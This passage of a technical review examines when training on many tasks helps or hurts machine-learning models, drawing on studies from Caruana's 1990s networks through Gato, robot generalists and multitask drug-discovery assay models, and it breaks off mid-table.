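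Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat standard numerical methods, 60 used a weak baseline. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven.

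They also sampled abstracts from the wider field of machine learning for such equations. Of 232 that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none only negative ones. These papers concern speed, not transfer, but researchers who build generalists have similar reasons to report the tasks that improved. The number of published successes is therefore a poor guide to how often transfer works.

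### A checklist for claims of transfer

1. Did the researchers train the same network without the other data, or only compare it with outside specialists?
2. Did both versions get the same target data and equally careful tuning?
3. Did the researchers match the steps on the target task, the total computation, or neither?
4. Does the result hold at more than one network size?
5. Would the same amount of extra data from the target domain have helped as much?
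6. Could test items, or close relatives of them, appear in any of the training datasets?
7. Which tasks got worse, and is the gain larger than the variation between repeated runs?
8. Did the researchers report every task and dataset they tried?

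## What has multitask research found since the 1990s?

Caruana's experiments in the 1990s were small, but his comparisons were careful. He trained joint and single-task networks on the same inputs, with several labels per input for the joint networks and one for the single-task networks. In the road simulator, he also tried four sizes of single-task network and compared the best with a joint network whose size he hadn't tuned, which gave single-task training an advantage.

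Joint training still reduced the error significantly on six of the simulator's nine tasks, by 8% to 30%, and made no significant difference to the other three. In a second experiment, he labelled pictures of doors from a robot's camera with ten facts each, such as where the door's edges were. The joint network's error was 23% lower for locating the doorknob and 31% lower for telling single doors from double ones.

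The third experiment used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, which other researchers had collected without joint training in mind. The aim was to identify patients at low risk of dying, whom doctors could treat at home. The network's inputs were limited to the 30 measurements available before admission, such as age and pulse. The results of 35 laboratory tests came too late, so Caruana trained the network to predict them as extra tasks. The death rate among the patients it then classed as low-risk was 6% to 12% lower than among those a single-task network chose. For example, when each network chose the safest half of all patients, 3.64% of the joint network's choices had died, compared with 3.86% of the single-task network's.

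Caruana also trained a network to predict what a robot would sense 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres ahead. Joint training cut the error by 11% at 8 metres. It raised the error by 3% at 1 metre, but that rise was small enough to be chance. He suspected that joint training often helps hard tasks at the expense of easy ones, because hard tasks have more room for improvement. He advised using a separate network for any task that does best alone, but keeping that task in the joint network to help the others.

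### Language and speech

In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) applied joint training to semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom in a sentence). They added tasks with human-labelled data, such as identifying parts of speech, and one task that needed no labels. For this task, a language model learned from 631 million words of Wikipedia to tell real passages from copies with one word randomly replaced.

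| Trained with role labelling | Words labelled wrongly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.33 |
| Parts of speech, phrases and names | 16.36 |
| Related words, such as synonyms | 15.17 |
| Language model | 14.30 |
| Parts of speech, phrases, names and language model | 14.44 |

The language model helped about three times as much as the first three labelled tasks together, and adding those tasks to the language model brought no further benefit. Collobert and Weston had trained the language model first and used what it learned about each word as the starting point for the other tasks. Their largest gain therefore came from a method close to what researchers now call pretraining.

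A follow-up, *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), supports this reading. All its networks started with word features from a language model, whether they were then trained on one task or several. Joint training raised the score for finding phrases from 93.63 to 94.10 out of 100, but in one design it lowered the score for finding names from 88.78 to 88.27. The paper concludes that joint training brought little or no improvement over training separate networks.

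In speech recognition, joint training helped more consistently. In 2013, Heigold, Vanhoucke and colleagues at Google trained one network on 11 languages and dialects, mostly Romance ones (*Multilingual Acoustic Models Using Distributed Deep Neural Networks*). The languages shared the network's lower layers, but each had its own upper layers. All 11 improved, and those with little data gained most. The share of words the system got wrong fell from 22.1% to 19.9% for Catalan, which had 100 hours of recordings, but only from 31.1% to 30.7% for Brazilian Portuguese, which had 1,450 hours.

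Even here, pretraining could provide much of the benefit. For European Portuguese, starting from a network trained on American English cut the error from 21.8% to 20.9%, and joint training cut it to 20.5%. The joint network took about four weeks to train, compared with up to two weeks for a single-language network.

### Which visual tasks help each other?

*Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) mapped which computer-vision tasks help with which others, using four million indoor images labelled for 26 tasks, such as estimating depth or detecting edges. The researchers trained a network for each task, froze the layers that produce its features, and trained a small add-on to do a different task from those features. They used the results of about 3,000 such tests to choose which tasks to learn in full and which to learn from another task's features with fewer labelled examples. For a set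 of ten tasks, this cut the labelled examples needed by about two thirds with nearly the same performance.

Surprisingly, transfer worked better from surface direction to depth than from depth to surface direction, even though the direction a surface faces is easy to calculate from a map of depths. The overall map of transfer between tasks hardly changed when Zamir and colleagues varied the network design or the amount of data.

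Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, used the same images to test joint training rather than transfer from frozen features. They trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of five tasks. With small networks of about 4 million weights, the average error from joint training was about 8% higher than that of separate networks of the same size for two tasks, and 19% higher for all five.

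But running five separate networks takes five times as much computation as running one joint network of the same size. When Standley and colleagues shrank the separate networks so that together they used no more computation than the joint one, joint training did 4% to 5% better with three or four tasks and about the same with five. So joint training lost or won depending on whether each separate network, or all of them together, got as much computation as the joint one.

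Which pairings worked also depended on the size of the network and the amount of training data. Training edge detection together with labelling the objects in an image made edge detection 35% worse in the small network but 28% better in a network with 16.5 million weights. When that larger network had only 5% of the training data, joint training made edge detection 22% worse. All three figures are comparisons with separate networks that need half as much computation. Across all pairs, what helped in the small network had almost no correlation with what helped in the large one. The results also didn't match the *Taskonomy* map, so a task that is good for pretraining may be a poor choice for joint training.

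Standley and colleagues conclude that tasks are much more likely to benefit from joint training in the larger network, but the number of results that improved rose only from 11 of 20 to 12. The average effect rose from a 1% loss to a 14% gain, but all of that gain comes from five very large improvements, four of them in edge detection. The other 15 results average about zero.

In their experiment with less data, the average gain fell to 3%, and only 8 of 20 results improved. This also goes against the common expectation that joint training helps most when data are scarce. The experiment still used about 200,000 images, though, so it doesn't cover tasks with only a few hundred examples.

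In 15 of 16 pairs that included surface direction, the other task improved, while surface direction usually got worse. This fits Caruana's advice to include a task for the sake of the others. In Standley and colleagues' experiments, the best set of five small networks had three that each trained on three tasks and two that each trained on one. Each of the three joint networks was used to predict only one of its tasks, and the other two were included only to improve those predictions.

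### Translation and the cost to large languages

In machine translation, training one model on many languages can improve results for languages with little data, but it often worsens them for languages with plenty. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes models that translate between English and 102 other languages. They beat the baselines on average across the ten language pairs tested, but according to the paper, some languages may suffer severe interference.

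Part of the loss can come from having to use the same saved version of a model for every language. The developers saved versions at different points in training and picked the one that did best on a mixture of languages. When they picked a version for German to English alone, the score for that pair rose to 38.07 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. That was a point higher than the best result from a rival joint model that had appeared to be better.

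*Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) reports that multilingual models usually do worse on languages with plenty of training data than models trained for one pair. Showing the model more examples from languages with little data makes this worse, and adding languages leaves less capacity for each. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* likewise reports that, without full knowledge of which languages help each other, designs that share more also produce more interference. It suggests a "brute-force approach" of making the model larger.

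Making the model larger helps, at least up to a point. The survey describes experiments in which larger models translated better in all languages. Adding layers was particularly useful for small languages, while models with wider layers were more prone to memorising. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* also found less interference in larger models, but it tested only 15 languages, always to or from English. It leaves open how large a model would have to be for many more languages and billions of examples.

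### Reinforcement learning across subjects

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and learns from their scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used a version in which a language model writes eight answers to each problem, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems from one subject and tested it on four. These included logic problems about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and puzzles of 36 other types.

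| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any subject improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Performance in science rose 27 percentage points over the course of training on science problems, but only 9 points with training on mathematics, less than with training on logic or puzzles. Performance on logic and puzzles improved substantially only with training on their own data.

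Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, less science, and few problems like the logic and puzzle ones. Reinforcement learning on any subject could then bring out mathematical ability the model already had, but not abilities it lacked. They didn't test this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned the answer format. The science test has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still below guessing, so the 9-point gain may have little to do with science. The science training problems were all multiple-choice, so the model learned the format along with the subject, which could account for part of the 27 points.

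### Why the order of training mattered

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on two subjects in turn. In these tests, the baselines were 82.8% in mathematics for a model trained only on mathematics and 38.3% in science for one trained only on science. Training on mathematics and then science gave slightly better scores on both, at 83.3% and 40.8%. Training in the reverse order gave much worse scores on both, at 77.8% and 25.4%.

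The drop in science looks like forgetting. While the model trains on mathematics, it sees no science examples that would correct changes harmful to its science answers. Its mathematical ability may have been harder to disturb because so much of it came from pretraining. But forgetting can't explain why mathematics, the most recent subject, also came out worse. Similarly, logic accuracy fell by 8 points when the model trained on logic after science, compared with 5 points when it trained on logic first.

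Mixing the subjects largely avoided these losses.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Scores in science and logic were higher after training on the mixture than after training on each subject alone, even though the two had interfered with each other when trained in sequence. Mathematics scores were slightly lower. A poor result from training in stages therefore doesn't show that two subjects are incompatible. However, the experiment used only one small model, differences of a point or two could be chance, and the mixed model trained on three times as many problems as each single-subject model.

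### Training separately and averaging the weights

*Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a language model with 15 billion weights that ServiceNow, a business software company, fine-tuned for mathematics, coding, science and office tasks. The company found that learning many tasks at once caused some interference, although training on mathematics also improved coding. It had far more examples for mathematics and coding than for tasks such as calling software tools.

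They therefore trained separate versions with a shared core of data, then averaged their weights. A weight of 0.2 in one version and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in an equal average. This can work because both versions start from the same pretrained model, so corresponding weights usually still have similar functions.

One version made three passes through a million examples with a balanced mix of subjects, and did best at using tools and answering questions from company documents. The other made up to eight passes through 200,000 examples weighted towards mathematics, and did best on olympiad-level problems. Later rounds of reinforcement learning improved performance on the office tasks but slightly weakened it on mathematics, so the developers averaged the models again to balance the two.

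*Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* attributes gains of more than 7% on a mathematics competition test and more than 5% on a test of tool use to this approach. But it gives no scores for a model trained on all the same data together, so it's unclear how much the averaging contributed. Each version was also trained on several subjects, so none was a true specialist. The method kept the benefits of shared data while letting the developers choose a different mix and length of training for each group of tasks.

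### What changed with scale

Larger models have more capacity for different tasks, which helps to explain why interference between languages shrank. Pretraining also changed where models get useful features. Caruana's networks learned them from a few extra labels, but by 2011 language networks could learn most of them from unlabelled text, and joint training on labelled tasks added little. A developer who starts from a broadly pretrained model may therefore gain little by adding more tasks during fine-tuning, even if the broad pretraining helped a great deal.

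Larger models still don't benefit equally in every subject. The same training mixture that improved performance in science and logic slightly reduced it in mathematics, much as joint training in the 1990s failed to improve the robot's shortest-range predictions. Neither the similarity of two tasks nor a shortage of data reliably predicts whether joint training will help.

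## Did generalist agents such as Gato beat specialists?

Gato usually fell short of specialists. Reed and colleagues trained it largely on recordings of specialist agents, so on most control tasks it was learning to imitate the model it had to beat. Later robot generalists have done better, but mainly after fine-tuning on a single task and with extra data from similar robots and tasks.

### How Gato handled different kinds of data

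A language model reads and writes tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text. Gato also uses tokens for actions and sensor readings. Text tokens are numbered from 0 to 31,999, and a button press is a whole number below 1,024. For continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the developers scaled each value to between −1 and 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal bins, and added 32,000 to the bin number. A scaled torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768, so it becomes token 32,768. Gato splits images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network converts into the same internal format as the tokens.

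Every task then becomes a sequence in which observations, such as a game screen, come before the expert's action. Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 1.18 billion weights. It learned to predict the next token whenever that token was text or an action. When it plays a game, it predicts a button press, receives the next screen and predicts again. Many tasks look alike, so the developers usually gave Gato part of a recorded demonstration first to show which task they wanted.

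Gato trained on 604 control tasks, which supplied about 85% of its training examples. The rest were text and captioned images.

### Gato's scores against experts

Reed and colleagues scored each control task so that random actions got 0% and the specialist that had produced the recordings got 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It also matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games.

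DeepMind then trained a network of the same design and size on only 51 Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them. In the other seven, the experts that supplied the recordings were below human level. Gato beat the average human on about 20 fewer games, apparently because of its broader training. This doesn't prove that the other tasks interfered, because Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training examples and it may simply have had less practice at the games.

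Reed and colleagues, who had kept Gato small so it could control a real robot without delays, suggested that a larger version might close the gap. Gato's average score rose with size across three versions, from 79 million weights to 1.18 billion. But a larger Atari specialist might have improved too, so this doesn't show that breadth would eventually help.

### Four new tasks

Reed and colleagues tested transfer more directly by leaving four tasks out of pretraining and then fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of each. To save computation, they used a version with 364 million weights. They compared a model pretrained on all the pretraining data with models pretrained only on data from the new task's domain, only on text and images, or not at all.

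| New task | What worked best | Text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Pretraining on everything | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Pretraining on everything, by a smaller margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world (DM Lab) | Same-domain data was enough | Helpful |
| Atari boxing | No pretraining | No benefit |

The pole and assembly tasks are Gato's best evidence of transfer between domains, because adding data from other domains improved results beyond what same-domain data achieved. In DM Lab, same-domain pretraining already brought the score close to the maximum, so there was little left to gain. Reed and colleagues suspect that text and images helped in DM Lab because its scenes look fairly natural. They also suspect that no pretraining data helped with boxing because its screen looks so unlike the other data, but four tasks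 are too few to test either explanation.

Gato's most striking result was learning to stack blue blocks on green ones with a real robot arm, after seeing robots stack only red on blue in pretraining. Its developers fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of the new task, which took under three hours to collect. Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But Gato's fine-tuning also included simulated demonstrations of the new task, which the other network may not have had. Gato had also already seen hundreds of thousands of stacking episodes, so its training on Atari games and image captions may have contributed little to the gain.

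These experiments show Gato's breadth much more clearly than they show transfer, since only two of four small tests gave evidence that distant tasks helped one another. Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) note in *Making Universal Policies Universal* that the method depends on finding patterns that generalise across the tokenised data. Two tasks put into the same format may still have no such patterns in common.

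Reed and colleagues argued that a generalist that adapts from a few demonstrations would be valuable even if it started out worse than a specialist, because robot data are scarce and laboratories must collect more whenever they change their hardware.

### RoboCat

In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) kept Gato's basic design but trained the model only on robot arms. It learned 240 variations of tasks such as stacking, lifting and inserting objects, and beat single-task models on most of the tasks they compared. The single-task models were image networks the team had fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, so they differed from RoboCat in design and size as well as in breadth of training.

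A better test of transfer compares RoboCat with a version of the same size that trained on only some of the building tasks. The full RoboCat did better on those tasks, even though it had many others to learn. Much of its additional data came from similar tasks, including more stacking, so this is evidence that adding closely related data helps. Size also mattered, since a version with 364 million weights did about as well as the full model at stacking but fell behind single-task models at building towers.

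On an established block-stacking test, RoboCat, Gato and a specialist had nearly the same average success rate, but their success rates on individual sets of blocks differed greatly.

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 75% | 61% | 74% | 95% | 88% | 79% |
| Gato | 58% | 59% | 81% | 96% | 96% | 78% |
| RoboCat | 87% | 70% | 82% | 93% | 68% | 80% |

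On this test, neither Gato's extra breadth nor RoboCat's focus on robots made much difference overall. At stacking blue on green, the narrower of the two RoboCat models reached 88% after 500 demonstrations, compared with Gato's 60%. The comparison is loose because Gato hadn't trained on that set of objects, but it gives no reason to think that training on games and captions is good preparation for stacking blocks.

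### Pooling data from many robots

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot. Using data from nine kinds of robot arm, they trained the same small network, with 35 million weights, on either one dataset or all of them together. Pooling raised the average success rate by about half for laboratories with little data, but it made the small network worse for those with plenty.

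| Robot | Small network, own data | Small network, pooled data | Large network, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The large network has 55 billion weights and was also trained on web text and images. Its results suggest that limited capacity was the problem, but they don't show that pooling the robots' data helped the large network, because the table has no results for a large network trained on only one robot's data.

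O'Neill and colleagues did make that comparison in another test, where Google's robot had to perform skills that appeared in the WidowX data but not in its own. The large network succeeded 27.3% of the time after training on the Google robot's data, and 75.8% after training on the pooled data. When they removed the main WidowX dataset from the pool, success fell to 42.8%, so about two thirds of the gain depended on data that contained those skills. With unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, pooling made almost no difference (62% without it and 61% with it).

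Web data helped much more than it had with Gato. A network with 5 billion weights had a 47% success rate with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds if it had first trained on web text and images, but only 1% if it had started from random weights. However, a network that large may be unable to learn well from robot data alone, so a smaller one would have been a fairer comparison.

### Robot and game agents since 2025

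*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports the most careful comparison with specialists. The team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks, and compared it with single-task models trained from scratch. Testers ran 1,800 trials on real robots without knowing which model they were watching.

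Without fine-tuning, the generalist was no better than the specialists. In eight comparisons on real robots, it did clearly worse in three, and the other five were too close to call, though a data-processing error may have lowered its performance. After fine-tuning on one task at a time, it did better than the specialists on average, both in simulation and on real robots. Its advantage was largest when conditions differed from those in training. On 16 simulated tasks from its pretraining, it clearly beat the specialists on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under altered ones, and lost on 1 in each case.

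On new simulated tasks, fine-tuning also needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match training from scratch. The winning models were specialists, each tuned for one task, but they depended on broad pretraining.

Training one model on many tasks at once still often lowers accuracy. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trained a robot hand to handle ten objects by trial and error. Ten specialists, each trained for 1,000 rounds, averaged about 94% success, while a single network trained with the same settings for 10,000 rounds reached 56%. A generalist that learned from the specialists' successful attempts reached 68%, even though it lacked some of the information available to them. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), single-task models were slightly more accurate on average, but training them in 16 separate runs took 2.9 times as many steps as one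 run on all 16 tasks for a similar improvement.

Data from humans or other robots can help a lot when they suit the target robot. *EWAM* (2026) reports that pretraining on human data raised a robot's success rate from 36.2% to 66.9%, with the design and the robot training held fixed. In *EgoX* (2026), adding other robots' demonstrations to human ones improved performance in five of six tests. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports that the effect of joint training depends on both data quality and the similarity between robots. With expert recordings, models trained on many robots did as well as models trained on one. When much of the data came from poor attempts, joint training still helped some four-legged robots but badly hurt humanoids, which had few similar robots in the dataset.

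The proportions of the data mixture also matter. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that one method for choosing how much of each dataset to use beat equal weighting by more than 40%. According to the survey, pooling can fail if the datasets are narrow and very different, because a model can learn to recognise which dataset a scene resembles instead of learning the task. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) therefore pairs demonstrations of similar tasks by different robots, to teach the model how their bodies correspond.

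Game-like environments give mixed results too. Hoepner and colleagues trained a planner for agents that navigate a simple grid and follow instructions. Each agent has a different set of moves. Pooling six agents' data improved task completion by up to 42.2% over training on one agent's data. Each agent had too few demonstrations to learn well alone, and all saw the same kind of grid. Separate models beat a joint one on the 26 Atari games mentioned earlier, which differ much more in how they look and play.

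The evidence from robotics still needs confirmation. He and Xu graded one claim of transfer from each of 185 papers. In 145 cases, the experiment isolated what was supposed to transfer, but only 15 of those also reported how much results varied. He and Xu found no independent replications. Success rates also leave out some of the work involved in using a generalist. As Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, engineers may still have to adapt a shared model's commands to each robot's controls and make sure the robot can recover from mistakes.

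### Experience from one science to another

An agent can also carry over experience without changing its weights. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems built on the same language model. Each system practised on scientific modelling problems and updated some combination of its notes, instructions, tools and code. The researchers then froze each system and tested it on 20 new problems, five each from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and Earth and space science.

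The table gives the average change in score across all 20 problems after practice in one science.

| System | Physics practice | Life sciences practice | Earth and space practice | Chemistry practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | +0.39% | +1.44% | +0.75% | +2.24% |
| SIA-H | −0.46% | −0.68% | −0.77% | −1.65% |
| HyperAgents | +1.68% | −2.48% | −0.30% | −1.61% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | +1.15% | +2.62% | −0.37% | +1.18% |

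EvoScientist's average score rose after practice in any of the sciences, while SIA-H's fell after practice in any of them, so the system mattered more than the subject. These averages include problems from the science each system had practised. When those problems are counted separately, the average gain is about 0.6% in the practised science and 0.1% in the others. Both gains are smaller than the standard error of EvoScientist's starting score alone, which was about 1%, so many of the changes in the table could be due to chance.

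Some individual effects were larger and easier to explain. After practising chemistry, EvoScientist scored 7.3% higher in physics but no better in chemistry. It had learned to check its models under the same conditions as the final test, which helped with two physics problems that required predictions beyond the range of the data. HyperAgents learned from physics that simple, smooth models work best on small datasets, but applying this rule to estimating chlorophyll in leaves made its predictions worse.

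## Does training on many assays improve drug discovery models?

Joint training usually improves predictions of how molecules behave in laboratory tests, though often only modestly. The gains seem to depend largely on whether the tests cover the same or similar molecules and give related results.

An assay is a laboratory test that measures what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks an enzyme or how quickly liver tissue breaks it down. A drug company may screen millions of molecules against one target, and often only 1% or 2% are active. A model that predicts the results lets chemists test the most promising molecules first.

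Many of these models take a molecular fingerprint as input, which is a fixed-length list of zeros and ones. To make one, a program records the fragment of the molecule around each non-hydrogen atom and sets a position in the list to one for each fragment. Molecules that share many fragments therefore have similar fingerprints.

In a joint network, all assays share a set of layers called the trunk, and each assay has its own output layer. Most molecules have results from only a few assays, so a molecule usually trains the trunk and only the output layers for those assays.

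### The Merck competition

In 2012 a team using neural networks won a public competition, run by the drug company Merck, to predict the activity of molecules in 15 datasets. *Using Deep Learning to Predict Molecule Activity with Its Structure* (Ma, 2018) reports an average correlation between predicted and measured activity of 0.70 for the winners. Merck's own method, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached 0.65. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in activity that the predictions account for, which was about 42% for Merck's method and 49% for the winners.

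According to Ramsundar, Kearnes and colleagues (2015), some drug researchers objected that a good result on 15 datasets could be luck, and that the gain was too small to justify a more complicated method. It was also unclear how much joint training had contributed, because the competition's winners combined joint networks with other techniques. In a 2006 study, joint networks for drug assays hadn't consistently beaten single-task ones.

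### 259 datasets in one network

Ramsundar and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, ran a much larger test. They collected 259 public datasets with 37.8 million measurements of 1.6 million molecules, and treated each dataset as a task. The largest group, PCBA, has 128 datasets from a public database of screening results. MUV has 17 datasets designed to avoid common pitfalls in such tests, and Tox21 has 12 on toxicity. Every model was nearly perfect on the remaining 102 datasets, so the researchers left those out of the comparison. They still trained on them, because removing them made predictions on the other datasets worse.

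They scored the models by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table gives the median AUC for each group.

| Datasets | Best single-task model | Same network, one task | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.873 |
| MUV | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.841 |
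| Tox21 | 0.790 | 0.740 | 0.818 |

On a typical PCBA dataset, the joint network ranked about 87 of 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 82 for the best single-task model. This comparison favored single-task training, because it used the best of four methods for each dataset. Even so, the best single-task model beat the joint network on only an estimated 12% to 24% of the datasets. The joint network's lead was larger in the matched comparison, against the same network trained on one task.

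The network's design mattered too. Its first layer had 2,000 units but its second had only 100, so each assay's output layer had few weights of its own. Some datasets had only about 30 active molecules, too few to fit many weights reliably. A joint network with a single layer of 1,200 units did worse, and on Tox21 it scored slightly below a random forest (0.785 against 0.790).

To see how the gain grew, Ramsundar and colleagues chose ten assays and trained joint networks on those ten plus a growing number of others, up to 249 in all. They repeated this ten times, each time adding the other assays in a different random order. Scores on several of the ten assays dipped at first, but all later improved, and nine ended above the single-task level. The average score was still rising at 249 assays, but more and more slowly.

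Adding assays also adds data, so the researchers then varied the two separately, using the 82 largest datasets. Spreading a fixed number of extra measurements over more assays improved the results, and so did adding measurements without changing the number of assays. Using more assays therefore seems to have helped in ways that more data alone would not, although the additional assays may also have brought in a wider range of molecules.

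The trunk was much less useful for assays it hadn't trained on. The researchers left ten assays out of the joint training, then used the trained trunk to initialize a separate network for each. Even when the trunk had trained on 249 datasets, this raised AUC by only about 0.01 on average, and some assays never benefited. When it had trained on only ten, many of the new assays did worse than with training from scratch. The gains of 0.06 to 0.10 over the same network in the table therefore seem to come mostly from including an assay in the joint training, rather than from general chemical knowledge that would carry over to any new assay.

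### Which assays gained

Ramsundar and colleagues looked for features of the datasets that predicted the gain. For each active molecule in a dataset, they counted the other datasets in which it was active, then averaged these counts. Datasets with a higher average tended to gain more. The average accounted for about a third of the variation in gains on a scale that gives extra weight to improvements near a perfect score, but only 9% of the variation in plain AUC gains.

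Training on many assays improved predictions for nearly every biological class of target, such as ion channels or proteases, and no class clearly gained more than the others. A chemist who grouped assays by protein type might therefore choose the wrong ones to train on together.

Shared active molecules could also help because some molecules interfere with the measurement itself and appear active in many assays. A joint network might simply learn to recognise these molecules. Ramsundar and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the MUV datasets, which had been cleaned of such molecules, also improved a lot. But MUV shares many molecules with PCBA, so the joint network may have benefited from other measurements of the same molecules.

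Ma, Yuting Xu and other researchers at Merck tested this kind of borrowing directly, using molecules that act on OX2, a receptor in the brain. They trained a network on OX2 together with each of the other 14 competition datasets in turn, and examined the pairing with OX1, a closely related receptor. Of the 3,704 molecules in the OX2 test set, 2,327 were also in the OX1 training set, and the activities of these shared molecules at the two receptors had a correlation of 0.65.

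That is as high as the random forest's average correlation in the competition. A molecule's known OX1 result alone could be about as informative as a typical prediction from the molecule's structure.

The researchers then kept the OX1 molecules but replaced their activities with invented ones. The joint network still used information from molecules with similar structures, so it did worse when the invented activities were uncorrelated with the real OX2 activities. In principle, a negative correlation can be as useful as a positive one, because each output layer can reverse the sign of a shared feature.

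Ma concludes that a helper dataset should come from a related experiment and contain molecules identical or very similar to those the chemist wants predictions for. Joint training is therefore useful to a company that has tested a molecule at one receptor and wants to predict its effect at another. The OX2 experiment is weaker evidence that joint training would help a company with a newly designed molecule unlike any it has tested.

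### Ten companies and one trunk

Drug companies were slow to adopt joint networks. In *Is Multitask Deep Learning Practical for Pharma?*, Ramsundar, Liu and colleagues (2017) blamed difficult software and a poor understanding of how robust the networks were. Companies also keep most of their measurements private, so no single company could train on all the relevant assays.

Ten of them got around this in a project called MELLODDY, which used federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stay with their owners. Each company kept its molecules, its results and the output layers for its own assays private. For each batch of examples, each company calculated how the weights of the trunk should change, and a secure system combined the changes from all ten. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports using more than 2.6 billion measurements, 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays.

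Testing the model fairly was also difficult, because the partners had to keep molecules that closely resembled the test molecules out of the training data without comparing their collections directly. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that information about which molecules at two companies resemble each other is commercially sensitive.

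All ten companies' models improved, but not by much. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the joint model closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score for classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% for predicting the strength of an effect. The companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 at classification, so a model that started at 0.70 would rise to 0.712.

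The companies also measured how many molecules a model could classify with high confidence. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by someone who took part in early discussions of the project, puts the median increase at 5.5%, while the review puts it at 12%. The blogger argues that even 5.5% is valuable, since it amounts to 55,000 molecules in a collection of a million. However, most of the added confident predictions were for inactive molecules.

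The gains were much larger for safety tests and for pharmacokinetics, which covers how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. This is probably because companies run similar assays of these kinds, while their disease targets differ more. More data continued to help, but with diminishing returns. These results compare the joint model with one trained on a single company's data, so they measure what the other nine companies' data added.

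Companies have continued this approach. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a five-company pilot for antibodies and similar drugs, and a platform on which Eli Lilly lets other companies use its models in exchange for training on their data. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) warns that sharing can't make up for measurements that are scarce across the industry, such as how well a drug works in patients.

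### Absorption and toxicity models since 2025

Newer models often read a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds instead of a fingerprint, and many are pretrained on millions of molecules without assay results. In *Multitask finetuning and acceleration of chemical pretrained models*, Adrian, Chung and colleagues (2025) at Merck and the chip company NVIDIA compared three of these newer models. Chemprop is not pretrained, KPGT is pretrained on 2 million molecules, and KERMT on 11 million. They trained each model on one assay at a time and on many together.

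The table shows five of the 25 public assays they used. Each cell gives the squared correlation between predicted and measured values, first for single-task training and then for joint training.

| Assay | Chemprop | KPGT | KERMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown by rat liver extract | 0.338 → 0.252 | 0.403 → 0.210 | 0.223 → 0.318 |
| Share unbound in human blood plasma | 0.618 → 0.658 | 0.662 → 0.668 | 0.631 → 0.632 |
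| Preference for oil over water | 0.695 → 0.738 | 0.703 → 0.699 | 0.702 → 0.742 |
| Binding to hERG, a heart protein | 0.443 → 0.506 | 0.524 → 0.462 | 0.470 → 0.520 |
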